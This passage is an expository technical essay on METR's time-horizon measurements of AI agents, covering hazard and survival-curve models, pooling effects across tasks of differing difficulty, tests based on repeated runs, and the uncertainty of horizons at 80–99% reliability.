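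Horizons at 50% and 80% success grow at the same pace, doubling every 212 and 213 days respectively in the original study, though one might expect reliable performance to improve more slowly. In Ududec's model, a better agent has a smaller factor, which lengthens its horizons at all success rates in the same proportion. Ord similarly explains the pattern by a hazard that halves every seven months. Cutting the hazard at all times by some factor lengthens every horizon by that factor only when the hazard is constant, although Ord says this holds for any shape of survival curve. On the log-logistic with β = 1, halving the hazard at all times triples the 50% horizon and multiplies the 80% horizon by 2.25.

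The 50% and 80% horizons may also follow matching trends simply because of how METR calculates them. METR notes that the two aren't fully independent, because both come from the same two-parameter curve. If all agents share a single slope, which Nguyen and Fithian found more accurate than separate slopes, the two horizons must grow at the same pace. The matching trends are therefore poor evidence for any particular mechanism of failure.

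The other two puzzles concern what METR's curve leaves unexplained. Ududec subtracted the predicted success rates from the actual ones and looked for patterns in the differences. Groups of models did unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, and groups of tasks went unexpectedly well or badly for the same models. Both patterns appear as blocks in a table of correlations.

When Ududec fitted the new model, the blocks among AI models disappeared, but the blocks among tasks remained. The improvement probably comes from the new model's difficulty factor for each task. METR's curve treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, as Moss (2026) points out in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. If a two-hour task is harder than most tasks of that length, many models will do worse on it than the curve predicts. Ududec doesn't know why the blocks among tasks remain. They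 might reflect how METR chose its tasks. They could also appear if some models had learned a specialty such as cryptography and others hadn't, since a single difficulty factor per task can't represent that.

### Five hypotheses about long tasks

*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, by a co-author of METR's time-horizon paper, lists a wider range of causes. One is random failure at each step, as in Ord's model. The author thinks this is definitely part of the explanation but warns against assuming that the time a task takes a human is proportional to the number of steps it takes an agent. Simple versions of the random-failure hypothesis also can't explain why the same agent has such different horizons in different fields.

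Two of the other hypotheses concern the content of long tasks. The first is that an eight-hour programming task usually calls for judgment about design, which models seem to lack, whereas a one-minute task has a clear right answer. The second is that long tasks require narrower expertise. METR avoids long tasks that are strings of short ones, and many of its longest are specialized problems in cryptography or machine learning. This second hypothesis is close to the know-how account, but the author doubts that it explains much of METR's data, because models seem to know those fields well. It may matter more for the work that AI can't yet do outside METR's suite.

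The remaining two concern how an agent behaves during a long run. Developers train models mostly on short tasks, so a run of many hours puts a model in unfamiliar conditions, and seeing its own mistakes may lead it to make more. Agents may also manage time and resources badly, for example by persisting with an approach that isn't working. Either problem would make late steps riskier than early ones, which would break the rule that two four-hour tasks are as risky as one eight-hour task. METR's choice of tasks also puts this rule in doubt, because an hour of a long task that isn't a string of short ones may be harder than an hour of a shorter task.

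### Failing at random or failing every time

Running the same task repeatedly can show whether an agent fails because the task gives it many chances to slip or because the task is too hard for it. An agent that slips at random should succeed on some attempts, while one that lacks a required ability should fail every time. The test is most informative for tasks near the agent's 50% horizon, because on much longer tasks even an agent that failed only by chance would nearly always fail.

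At the 50% horizon, an agent might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the rest, or every run might be a coin flip. Zhao shows that two runs per task are enough to tell these extremes apart. Both runs succeed on half of the tasks in the first case and on a quarter in the second.

METR's six runs per task give a sharper comparison. These are the shares of tasks at the 50% horizon on which all six runs should have the same result, beside what METR found for GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon:

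| Account | Six identical results |
|---|---|
| The same constant hazard on every task | 3% |
| Constant hazards that vary enough between tasks to give METR's curve with β = 1 | 29% |
| Bradley–Terry, if each task keeps its numbers from run to run | 29% |
| Missing know-how only | 100% |
| GPT-5, as measured | about 67% |

Both rows show 29% for the same reason. In each case, an agent's chance of success on a randomly chosen task is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so six runs all succeed or all fail on an average of two tasks in seven. GPT-5's runs agreed much more often than that, though not always. Across all of METR's tasks and agents, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and had the success rates that METR's curve predicts.

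An agent can fail a task repeatedly even if it has the necessary skills. It might misread an ambiguous instruction the same way each time, or the scoring program might reject a correct answer. Whatever the cause, more attempts help much less than a constant hazard implies. If GPT-5's runs on tasks near its horizon had been independent, each with a 50% chance of success, six attempts would have produced at least one success on 98% of the tasks, but they did so on about two-thirds.

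## Whether the failure rate falls as a task goes on

There is reason to expect the hazard to change during METR's backtesting job, rather than stay the same from the first hour to the last. If most of the decisions that can make the job fail come early, such as how to read the old program's fee rules, the hazard should fall once the agent has got them right. If small mistakes pile up in the code, it should rise. The difference matters most on tasks well beyond the agent's horizon, where the agent has a fair chance of success if the hazard falls but almost none if it rises.

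### A curve with a changing hazard

The Weibull curve adds one parameter to the exponential:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

The scale s stretches or shrinks the whole curve along the time axis. The shape κ determines how the hazard changes, because the hazard at length t is proportional to t^(κ−1). With κ = 1 the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's exponential. Each time t doubles, the hazard falls by 24% if κ = 0.6 and doubles if κ = 2.

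In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found that the shape parameter, κ, was below 1 for every AI model, which means the failure rate falls as a task goes on. κ was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for the people METR had timed. Newer models had longer horizons because their scale parameter was larger, while κ showed no trend.

These shapes imply quite different success rates away from the 50% horizon:

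| Task length, in 50% horizons | κ = 1 | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| 1/4 | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

The last column comes close to the human success rates that a constant hazard couldn't explain. For a given 50% horizon, a low κ means more successes on very long tasks but more failures on short ones.

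Hamilton's explanation was that people are better at correcting their errors, and he compared them to whales. Whales have far more cells than people and live a long time, but they don't get cancer correspondingly often, probably because large animals have evolved better ways to correct errors in their cells. Hamilton also suggested that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later. This second explanation is about understanding the task at the start rather than correcting errors along the way. A low κ is consistent with both.

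This result led Ord to give up the assumption of a constant hazard in February 2026, because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have been enough, since the Weibull curve includes the exponential as a special case and so can't fit worse. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because they all attempted the same tasks. If something about those tasks flattens one model's curve, it will probably flatten the others' too.

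Claude Opus 4.5 had a very long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. On a Weibull curve, the ratio between the two depends only on κ. The 80% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon at κ = 0.6 and about a twenty-first at κ = 0.37. Ord therefore expected Opus 4.5 to have a low κ, close to the human one, but the fit gave it a κ like that of other AI models and a scale like that of humans. Ord couldn't explain this and suspected noise, since there is little data on any single model.

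METR's log-logistic curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull, or slightly better. The choice between them greatly affects estimated horizons at 99% reliability, but the hazard falls across METR's tasks under both. If the log-logistic is read as a survival curve with β = 1, its hazard is 1/(h + t), where h is the 50% horizon, so the hazard has halved by t = h. Neither curve shows whether the hazard falls within any one task.

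### How hard tasks drop out

Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour, and the other half are hard, with a constant hazard of 2 per hour. Start 500 runs on each kind:

| Hours | Easy-task runs still going | Hard-task runs still going | Pooled hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 476 | 184 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 452 | 68 | 0.35 |
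| 2 | 409 | 9 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 335 | 0 | 0.10 |

The pooled hazard is the average over the runs that are still going. It starts halfway between 0.1 and 2 per hour and drops to about 0.14 after two hours, because nearly all the hard-task runs have failed by then. Each run's own hazard stays constant throughout. An agent two hours into a hard task still faces a hazard of 2 per hour, as it did in the first minute.

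The effect is large enough to explain figures like Hamilton's. In this example the 50% horizon is about 67 minutes, and success on eight-hour tasks is 22%. A Weibull curve through those two points has κ = 0.39, close to the human value, even though κ would be exactly 1 for either kind of task alone.

Demographers have known for decades that a group's failure rate can fall even when no member's risk does. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives the example of released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending declines with time since release. This decline could occur without any person becoming less likely to reoffend. If there were two groups, each with a constant risk, the rate would fall as people in the high-risk group reoffended early and left the count.

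The pooled hazard can fall even when no individual's hazard falls and some rise. Vaupel and Yashin give the example of a batch of machines in which some are defective and break down at a high, constant rate, while the rest slowly wear out. The defective machines fail first, so the breakdown rate for the whole batch initially drops. Someone who watched only briefly would see a steady decline and could conclude that the machines improve with use.

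Medical statisticians meet the same problem in clinical trials. In *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026) construct an example in which half the patients have a hidden genetic risk. Untreated patients with the risk have a constant hazard of 0.5, and those without it have a constant hazard of 0.1. By time 5, only 21 of the 173 surviving untreated patients have the risk, and the hazard for the untreated group as a whole has fallen toward 0.1. They conclude that a hazard describes the event rate among the survivors at each moment, and generally not each individual's risk. They add that the distortion is smaller if events are rare or the hidden differences are modest. On METR's tasks, however, failures are common and the differences between tasks are large.

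Ord had noted this averaging effect in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. It also weakens Hamilton's comparison between people and agents. The human curve combines results from different people as well as different tasks, which would lower κ even if people were no better than agents at correcting errors.

Repeated runs confirm that tasks differ this much, and not only in METR's suite. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) collected runs in which the same model attempted the same task several times. In three collections, only 22 to 28% of the model–task pairs included both a success and a failure. In two others, with ten attempts per task, the figures were 35 and 41%. One agent solved one bug-fixing task in the Django web framework in nine of ten attempts and another such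 task in only one.

Differences in failure rate between tasks have misled people who build failure detectors for agents. These detectors often score between 0.85 and 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues built a predictor that used only the overall failure rate of each attempt's task. It scored up to 0.945 across all tasks, but exactly 0.5 at telling failed from successful attempts at the same task. Detectors that used data from the run scored only 0.50 to 0.55 on that comparison early in the run, and somewhat better later. A pattern that seems to describe how a run unfolds may therefore come almost entirely from differences between tasks.

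### A lower bound and no upper bound

The two-group example proves that constant hazards can produce a falling pooled hazard. Zhao worked out which other within-task hazards could produce the same success curve. In Zhao's model, an agent completes a given task of length t with probability

e^(−Z(t/s)^k)

where k is the shape within a task and Z is the task's frailty, a hidden multiplier on its hazard. A task with Z = 2 is twice as hazardous throughout as a task with Z = 1. The frailties can follow any distribution, provided that it is the same for short and long tasks.

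Averaging over tasks with different frailties flattens the success curve. For simplicity, write u for (t/s)^k. If the frailties follow what statisticians call a positive stable distribution, the average of e^(−Zu) is e^(−u^a), where a is a number between 0 and 1. Putting (t/s)^k back in place of u gives

e^(−(t/s)^(ak))

This is a Weibull curve whose shape parameter across tasks is κ = ak. A fitted κ of 0.6 could therefore come from identical tasks whose hazard falls (k = 0.6, a = 1), varied tasks whose hazard is constant (k = 1, a = 0.6), or even more varied tasks whose hazard rises steadily (k = 2, a = 0.3).

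But a can't exceed 1. If it did, failures on very short tasks would be so rare that the average frailty would have to be zero, and no task would ever fail. Mixing tasks can therefore make the curve flatter than the within-task shape but never steeper, so k must be at least κ. Zhao proves that k must likewise be at least β for METR's log-logistic curve. Neither curve sets an upper limit on k.

Hamilton's values of κ are therefore consistent with a falling hazard within tasks but don't show that there is one. More tasks or more precise human timings wouldn't settle the question, because the different explanations predict exactly the same curve. Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard and got a fitted κ of 0.53, lower than the values Hamilton had found for leading models.

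A steep curve is more informative than a flat one because, within this model, if β is above 1, k must be too, and the hazard must rise. On a log-logistic curve, β exceeds 1 whenever the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR's later figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would meet that condition, but slopes for individual agents are noisy.

Others reached similar conclusions at about the same time. Pranay Mahendrakar argued in an October 2026 preprint that the constant-hazard, step-by-step and log-logistic accounts describe different levels of the same data, and Zhao credits Mahendrakar with making the point informally there. *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2027, went further. According to Zhao, it used repeated runs to estimate how much METR's tasks differ, corrected the Weibull fits for those differences,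 and found shape parameters above 1.

### How repeated runs help

The competing explanations require different amounts of variation in difficulty between tasks. Researchers can measure this variation by running each task more than once and checking how often the runs agree. In the two-group example, an agent succeeds on 90% of easy one-hour tasks and 14% of hard ones, an average of 52%. Two independent runs of the same task both succeed 82% of the time if it is easy and 2% if it is hard, an average of 42%. If every task had the same 52% chance of success, both runs would succeed only 27% of the time.

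The 42% chance of two successes on one-hour tasks is also the chance that a single run succeeds on a two-hour task in the same example. We should expect this if the hazard is constant, because two one-hour runs then carry as much risk as one two-hour run. If all tasks were equally hard and the hazard fell as the pooled curve suggests, the chance of two successes would be 27%, and a single run would have the same chance on a task of about six hours.

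Zhao generalizes this comparison. If a task's chance of success is e^(−Z(t/s)^k), the chance that two independent runs both succeed is its square, e^(−2Z(t/s)^k). Moving the 2 inside the brackets turns it into 2^(1/k):

e^(−Z(2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)

This is the chance that one run would succeed if the task were 2^(1/k) times as long and had the same frailty. Since it is true for every value of Z, it is also true of the average over all tasks:

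(chance that two runs both succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

On a plot where each unit along the horizontal axis is a doubling of task length, the curve for two successes is the single-run curve moved 1/k units to the left. A shift of exactly one unit means that the hazard is constant, and a larger shift means that it falls as the task goes on. A smaller shift means that it rises. The later part of the task is then riskier, so the total risk doubles before the task is twice as long.

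Here is how often both runs would succeed on tasks at the 50% horizon if the single-run curve were a log-logistic with β = 0.8:

| Hazard within a task | k | Increase in length with the same effect as a second run | Both runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 2.4-fold | 33% |
| Constant | 1 | 2-fold | 36% |
| Rising | 2 | 1.4-fold | 43% |
| Each task always or never solved | no limit | none | 50% |

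The differences are only a few percentage points, so the method needs many tasks and many runs. But it doesn't depend on the Weibull formula. Zhao proves that if the average hazard since the start of a task never rises as the task goes on, the shift is at least one doubling at every length.

The method depends on runs of the same task being independent. If METR launched several runs together and a server problem ruined all of them, their outcomes would match for a reason unrelated to the task. The tasks would then seem more varied than they are, and k would come out too high, which would look like a rising hazard. To guard against this, Zhao repeated the analysis with pairs of runs from different batches, counting runs as separate batches if they started at least an hour apart.

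### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao applied the method to both of METR's public releases of individual run results. The first, for the original suite, has about 41,600 runs, and the second, for Time Horizon 1.1, has about 24,000. The releases share 155 tasks, so the second isn't an independent check on the first.

Neither showed evidence of a falling hazard. Zhao tried hundreds of combinations of model and method, for example leaving out the shortest tasks or weighting the tasks differently. If k were clearly below 1, the 95% interval for the shift would lie entirely above one doubling, but it didn't in any of the main analyses. Many of the intervals were wide, so this doesn't rule out a falling hazard, but it removes the support that the Weibull fits seemed to give it.

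For the strongest models the estimates pointed toward a rising hazard. These are the counts of models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes for which the whole interval for k lay above 1:

| Runs used | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tasks of up to four hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
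| Tasks with estimated human times | – | 0 of 6 |

The five models in the first release were o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with estimated k ranging from about 2.2 to 4.1. The estimate for GPT-5 was 3.7, which would mean that the hazard rises more than sixfold each time progress through a task doubles. In the second release, the estimate for GPT-5 was only 2.2, which shows how much these numbers depend on the tasks.

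A different measurement from the same data agrees with the overall direction. In a preprint that Zhao cites, Alfredo Merlet Echavarría calculated how much shorter tasks must be for four runs in a row to succeed half the time than for a single run to do so. With a constant hazard, they would need to be four times shorter. The average across models was 2.3 to 2.4 times, which corresponds to a k of about 1.6.

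The zero out of ten result is the most serious weakness in the evidence for a rising hazard. Restricting the second release to tasks that METR had timed removes most of the tasks of eight hours or more, and the smaller sample widens the intervals, but the estimates also moved. The median shift across models was 0.66 doublings for all tasks, 0.78 for the timed tasks and 0.98 for the tasks with estimated times, although the last figure covers fewer models. A shift of 0.98 is almost exactly what a constant hazard would give. Neither kind of task shows as steep a rise as the two together, so part of the result may come from mixing them. Zhao suggests this explanation, along with errors in the human times, but could not confirm either.

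Random errors in the human times should make the rise harder to detect, because they blur the success curve. They also make the shift look larger. When Zhao made an exploratory correction for such errors, the median shift for the strongest models dropped from 0.52 to 0.43 doublings in the second release and from 0.39 to 0.34 in the first. Systematic errors, however, could look like a rising hazard. If the experts who estimated times for the longest tasks tended to guess too low, success would appear to fall too quickly at the long end.

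Agreement between runs launched together is a smaller concern. Zhao found almost no extra agreement within batches, but the test would usually have missed a modest amount. For the strongest models in the first release, the test couldn't exclude enough extra agreement to overturn the result, so the evidence for those models depends on the comparison between batches. That comparison can't remove the effect of a cause common to every batch, such as a change in how METR decided which tasks to rerun.

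### The first hour of a longer task

All these estimates of k compare tasks of different lengths. They show how the hazard changes during a run only if the start of a long task is as hard as the same work would be on its own, which is called the prefix assumption. If longer tasks are harder from the first minute, the success rate will fall steeply with length even if the hazard never rises during a run.

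Suppose that an agent completes 95% of one-hour tasks and 44% of four-hour tasks, which is what k = 2 predicts for tasks of equal frailty. At least three accounts fit:

| What happens | Success at 1 hour | Success at 4 hours | Still correct after the first hour of a 4-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard rises during a run, and length has no other effect | 95% | 44% | 95% |
| The hazard is constant during a run but proportional to the task's total length | 95% | 44% | 81% |
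| The hazard falls during a run, but longer tasks are much harder throughout | 95% | 44% | 66% |

In the last row, the shape within a run is 0.5, so the hazard falls, as Ord and Hamilton supposed. The effect of length on difficulty adds 1.5, for a total of 2. The accounts predict the same final results and differ only in the last column, which METR's data don't contain. Without the prefix assumption, even a reliable estimate of k above 1 would therefore not show whether the hazard rises or falls as an agent works.

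Zhao proves that this problem doesn't depend on the formula or the estimation method. As long as each task's chance of success would fall if the task were longer, a single survival curve can fit its success rates at the different lengths. A model that assumes every short task is the beginning of a longer one then fits all the final results perfectly, whatever happened in the early steps. Even if longer tasks make their own early steps harder, success rates usually still fall with length, and then one can't tell from the final results that the assumption is wrong.

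Final results can contradict the assumption only in unusual cases, such as a higher success rate on longer tasks. Zhao gives a subtler example, in which an agent always solves half of the 24-step tasks and never solves the rest, but has a 50% chance of solving each 48-step task. The average success rate is 50% at both lengths, so the contradiction can't be seen by running each task once. It can be seen by running each task many times. Under the assumption, success can only become less likely as a task gets longer, so the tasks that the agent never solved at 24 steps can't have a 50% chance of success at 48.

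The assumption is doubtful for METR's tasks, because an eight-hour project often starts with reading a larger program and making design choices that a one-hour task doesn't require. In Zhao's own experiments, two open models working through simple arithmetic chains made more errors on the same early steps when those steps belonged to a longer task.

Testing the assumption on agents would require scoring their work partway through. METR could make two versions of the backtesting job. One would ask only for the kernels that apply fees and fill orders, and the other would ask for the whole program, starting with the same kernels. Graders would check those kernels in both versions. If agents got them right less often in the full job, length would be making the early work harder. Zhao shows that running the same task at both lengths gives an exact statistical test. Using different tasks at each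 length also works if their openings are comparable, but it can miss cases where length helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

Checking an agent's work at two points within the full job would show how the hazard changes without relying on the prefix assumption. Suppose the work on some task is still correct after the first quarter of the job in 80% of runs. If the average hazard didn't rise, the work should still be correct at the halfway point in at least 64% of runs (80% squared). A lower figure would mean the second quarter was riskier than the first. Zhao's version of this test averages over many tasks and estimates the squared term from pairs of runs, so differences in difficulty between tasks don't distort it. The results still apply only to tasks of the length tested.

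This test is more complicated for agents than for arithmetic chains scored by their first error, because an agent may have a wrong total at the first checkpoint and fix it before the second. The share of correct runs could therefore rise as well as fall. To separate new errors from repairs, graders would have to record which runs were wrong at each checkpoint, not just how many.

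## Horizons at high reliability

Some work is worth giving to an agent only if the agent almost always succeeds. Thomas Kwa, in a January 2026 note for METR, put the threshold at 98% or more for some tasks where reliability is critical and results are hard to check. A 50% horizon gives only one point on the success curve. Finding the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time also requires knowing the curve's shape.

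For an agent with a 50% horizon h, the horizon at a required success rate s is:

- constant hazard: h × log₂(1/s)
- log-logistic: h × (1/s − 1)^(1/β)
- Weibull: h × (log₂(1/s))^(1/κ)

With a 50% horizon of ten hours, and κ = 0.6 as in the fits to METR's data, these give:

| Curve | Success at 5 hours | Success at 20 hours | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 71% | 25% | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes | 52 seconds |
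| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 67% | 33% | 2.5 hours | 6 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 64% | 36% | 1.8 hours | 2 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 63% | 35% | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

The last two curves are within two percentage points of each other at 5 and 20 hours, but their 99% horizons differ almost fourfold and their 99.9% horizons almost tenfold. On short tasks, the chance of failure is roughly proportional to t^β or t^κ. To make failure ten times rarer, you have to shorten the task tenfold if the exponent is 1, 18-fold if it is 0.8 and 46-fold if it is 0.6.

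If horizons at every success rate keep doubling together every seven months, the 99% horizon of such agents would reach ten hours after 43 months under a constant hazard and 71 months under the Weibull curve. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, it would take 26 and 44 months, respectively. The choice of curve therefore changes the projected date by 18 to 28 months, depending on the doubling time.

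### How many easy tasks it would take

METR's data can't settle which curve is right. When Hamilton compared the Weibull with METR's logistic fit on 14 language models, each curve fitted seven models better. Holmes and Schmitt likewise found that exponential and logistic curves ranked AI models on Project Euler in much the same order and gave similar 50% horizons. But on the curves fitted to METR's data, Ord puts the Weibull's 99% horizon at one-twentieth of the log-logistic's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because its mechanism seems more plausible, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

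The curves differ on easy tasks, where failures are rare. On one-minute tasks, the ten-hour agent would fail about 15 times in 1,000 under the Weibull curve and six times under the log-logistic with β = 0.8, so a thousand varied tasks could probably distinguish those two curves. Even 10,000 one-minute tasks would produce only about 12 failures under a constant hazard and 17 under the log-logistic with β = 1, a difference that could easily be chance. Hamilton estimates that telling curves apart at failure rates of around one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally varied ones, whereas METR's whole suite has 228.

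Checking whether an agent is 99% reliable at one length requires about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, according to Kwa's note for METR. An agent that fails 1% of the time would still pass 300 independent tasks in a row about 5% of the time, so a perfect score on fewer tasks would be weak evidence. The tasks have to be diverse because a narrow set might leave out the type that the agent fails. They also need to be almost free of mistakes. If 2% of them are broken or unfairly scored, no agent can score above 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon of every model is zero.

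Agents may also fail at a small rate that doesn't depend on task length. In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry modeled this by capping the success rate at 99.5%, loosely inspired by research showing that people fail trivial tasks about once in 100 or 200 attempts. For the ten-hour agent on a log-logistic curve with β = 1, this cap would halve the 99% horizon from six minutes to three, and there would be no 99.9% horizon because even the shortest tasks would have a success rate of at most 99.5%.

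None of the figures for very short horizons should be taken literally. Hamilton's fit for people has κ = 0.37, and the people METR timed had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half. Extending the fitted curve gives them a 99% horizon of less than a tenth of a second. A formula that fits well on tasks of several hours may not apply to tasks of a few seconds.

### How modelling choices move the 80% horizon

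The 80% horizon is closer to the data, but it still depends on how METR fits the curve. Kwa describes it as something of an afterthought in the original study. METR fits a single two-parameter curve to both easy and hard tasks, so an agent that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

Barry found that failures on easy tasks distort the fit in a similar way. METR's curve gives an extremely high chance of success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. The fitting method penalizes such unlikely failures heavily, so they make the whole curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

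To show the size of the effect, Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. A coding mistake had also raised recent models' 50% horizons. METR's program penalized steep slopes until March 2026, and removing the penalty lowered those horizons by up to 20%.

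Giving all agents a single slope also reduces the distortion, and it predicted held-out results best of the methods Barry compared. For Opus 4.6, it raises the 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to about 95. Extending the same two curves to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds with Opus 4.6's own slope and two minutes with the shared one. The two estimates therefore differ by a factor of six or seven at 99%, much more than at 80%.

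Errors in the human times lower the 80% horizon too. If a task rated at one hour actually takes people four, an agent that fails it looks unreliable on short tasks. Barry's correction for such errors brought the methods' estimates closer together. Across four of them, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon then ranged from 6.8 to 7.9 hours and its 80% horizon from 74 to 90 minutes. The correction is very uncertain because it adds more noise to the times and extrapolates back to zero noise.

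The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Leaving out the 34 tasks that METR has made public cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to about seven hours, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of machine-learning research problems among them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. When Barry removed the public tasks, the 80% horizon moved more than the 50% horizon for many recent models.

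Nguyen and Fithian tested estimates of the 80% horizon directly. Their score penalizes a failure on a task shorter than the estimated horizon four times as heavily as a success on a longer one, because failures should be that much rarer if the estimate is right. Their two models, which let difficulty rise unevenly with human time, scored better on held-out tasks than METR's single-slope curve. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest AIs the fitted curves were nearly the same.

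The flat stretch between two and 30 minutes still makes it hard to measure strong agents' horizons at high reliability. The four curves for the ten-hour agent give 95% horizons from 8 to 44 minutes, largely inside that stretch. Success rates barely change with task length there, so a small error in the measured rate can move the horizon across most of the stretch.

The largest shift comes from differences between tasks of the same length. Moss estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for an AI as an average task 4.7 times as long. An 80% horizon can therefore mean either the length at which the agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task of that length.

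The two definitions differ because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of attempts at a task of average difficulty, and its odds of success are inversely proportional to a task's effective length. On tasks of the same length, its success rate drops to 46% if the task is one standard deviation harder, but rises only to 95% if it is one standard deviation easier. The definitions agree at 50% success, but at 80% Moss found that they differ by about an order of magnitude. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes on random ones, compared with METR's original figure of 15 minutes.

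The horizon for random tasks is the relevant one for someone handing over whatever work comes up, but Moss's estimate of 0.8 minutes is probably too low. METR researchers replied that their curve is already close to an average over random tasks because it fits the runs on all tasks together, and Moss withdrew the claim that METR's curve described average tasks. A statistician working with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons for random tasks about twice as long as METR's. One possible reason for Moss's lower estimate is that it counts errors in guessed human times as real differences in difficulty.

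### Two meanings of "80% reliable"

An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs might solve 80% of tasks every time and never solve the rest. It might also solve every task 80% of the time. As at the 50% horizon, repeated runs tell the two cases apart:

| Result | Solves 80% of tasks every time | Solves every task 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 80% | 80% |
| All four runs succeed | 80% | 41% |
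| At least one of four succeeds | 80% | 99.8% |

Researchers call the chance that all k runs succeed pass^k, and the chance that at least one does pass@k. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the standard way to estimate both from n runs of which c succeeded. Pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Pass@k is one minus the share of groups of k runs that contain only failures, or 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). If an agent succeeds in four of six runs, pass^2 is 40% and pass@2 is 93%. The estimates require each run to start afresh, unaffected by files or changes left by earlier runs.

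Real agents fall between the two columns of the table. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon for four successes in a row was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for one. For the ten-hour agent, that would be about 4.2 hours. On a log-logistic curve with β = 1, a single run succeeds on 70% of tasks of that length. If every task had the same 70% chance, all four runs would succeed only 24% of the time, rather than the 50% that defines the horizon.

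*ORAgentBench* (2026) shows a case with more variation between runs. It tests agents on operations research, the mathematics of planning problems such as scheduling. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, working in the Claude Code agent program, attempted 107 tasks three times each. It solved 14 tasks every time, 33 once or twice, and 60 never. Its average success rate in a single run was about 27%. Someone able to recognize a correct answer could have raised that to 44% by picking the best of the three attempts at each task. Of the 34 tasks in the hardest group, the agent solved 11 at least once but only one all three times.

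Retries help with tasks that an agent solves only some of the time. If it has an independent 80% chance on each attempt and a perfect checker rejects bad results, three attempts raise its chance of success to 99.2%. An imperfect checker limits this gain. Suppose it accepts every good result but lets through one bad result in ten. Each attempt then produces an accepted good result 80% of the time and an accepted bad one 2% of the time, so even with unlimited retries, only 97.6% of accepted results are good. Reaching 99% would require a checker that lets through no more than about one bad result in 25.

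On tasks that the agent always fails, more attempts give the same checker more chances to accept a wrong result. Over five attempts, the chance that it accepts at least one is 41% if its mistakes are independent. Checking doesn't make the agent more capable, but it exposes failures that would otherwise go unnoticed, so it is still useful on these tasks if people stop after a few rejections and do the work themselves.

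An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks would be almost perfectly reliable if people could tell in advance which tasks those were. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a February 2026 paper, and Princeton's accompanying tracker measure whether agents' own confidence could help identify these tasks. In recent models, stated confidence now matches average accuracy noticeably better, but the models' ability to tell the tasks they will solve from those they will fail has stagnated. If an agent correctly reports 80% confidence on every task, that doesn't help people decide which fifth to withhold from it.

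## Errors that make later errors more likely

The formula p^n assumes that an agent is as reliable on its hundredth step as on its first, and as reliable in a long task as in a short one. At least four things could make that false. METR's backtesting job could involve any of them, and each calls for a different test. (A model's context is all the text it has in front of it when it produces its next output.)

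| Cause | In the backtesting job | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer context | After hours of work, the agent overlooks a fee rule it read at the start | Give the model a long history without errors |
| The model's own earlier errors | After several careless kernels, the agent writes another | Vary the errors in the history but not its length |
| A longer input from the start | The old program is so long that the agent misreads it more often | Set the same first steps in a short task and a long one |
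| A wrong record of the current state | The agent believes it has replaced a kernel that is still in use | Compare the agent's record with the truth at each step |

### Keeping a running sum

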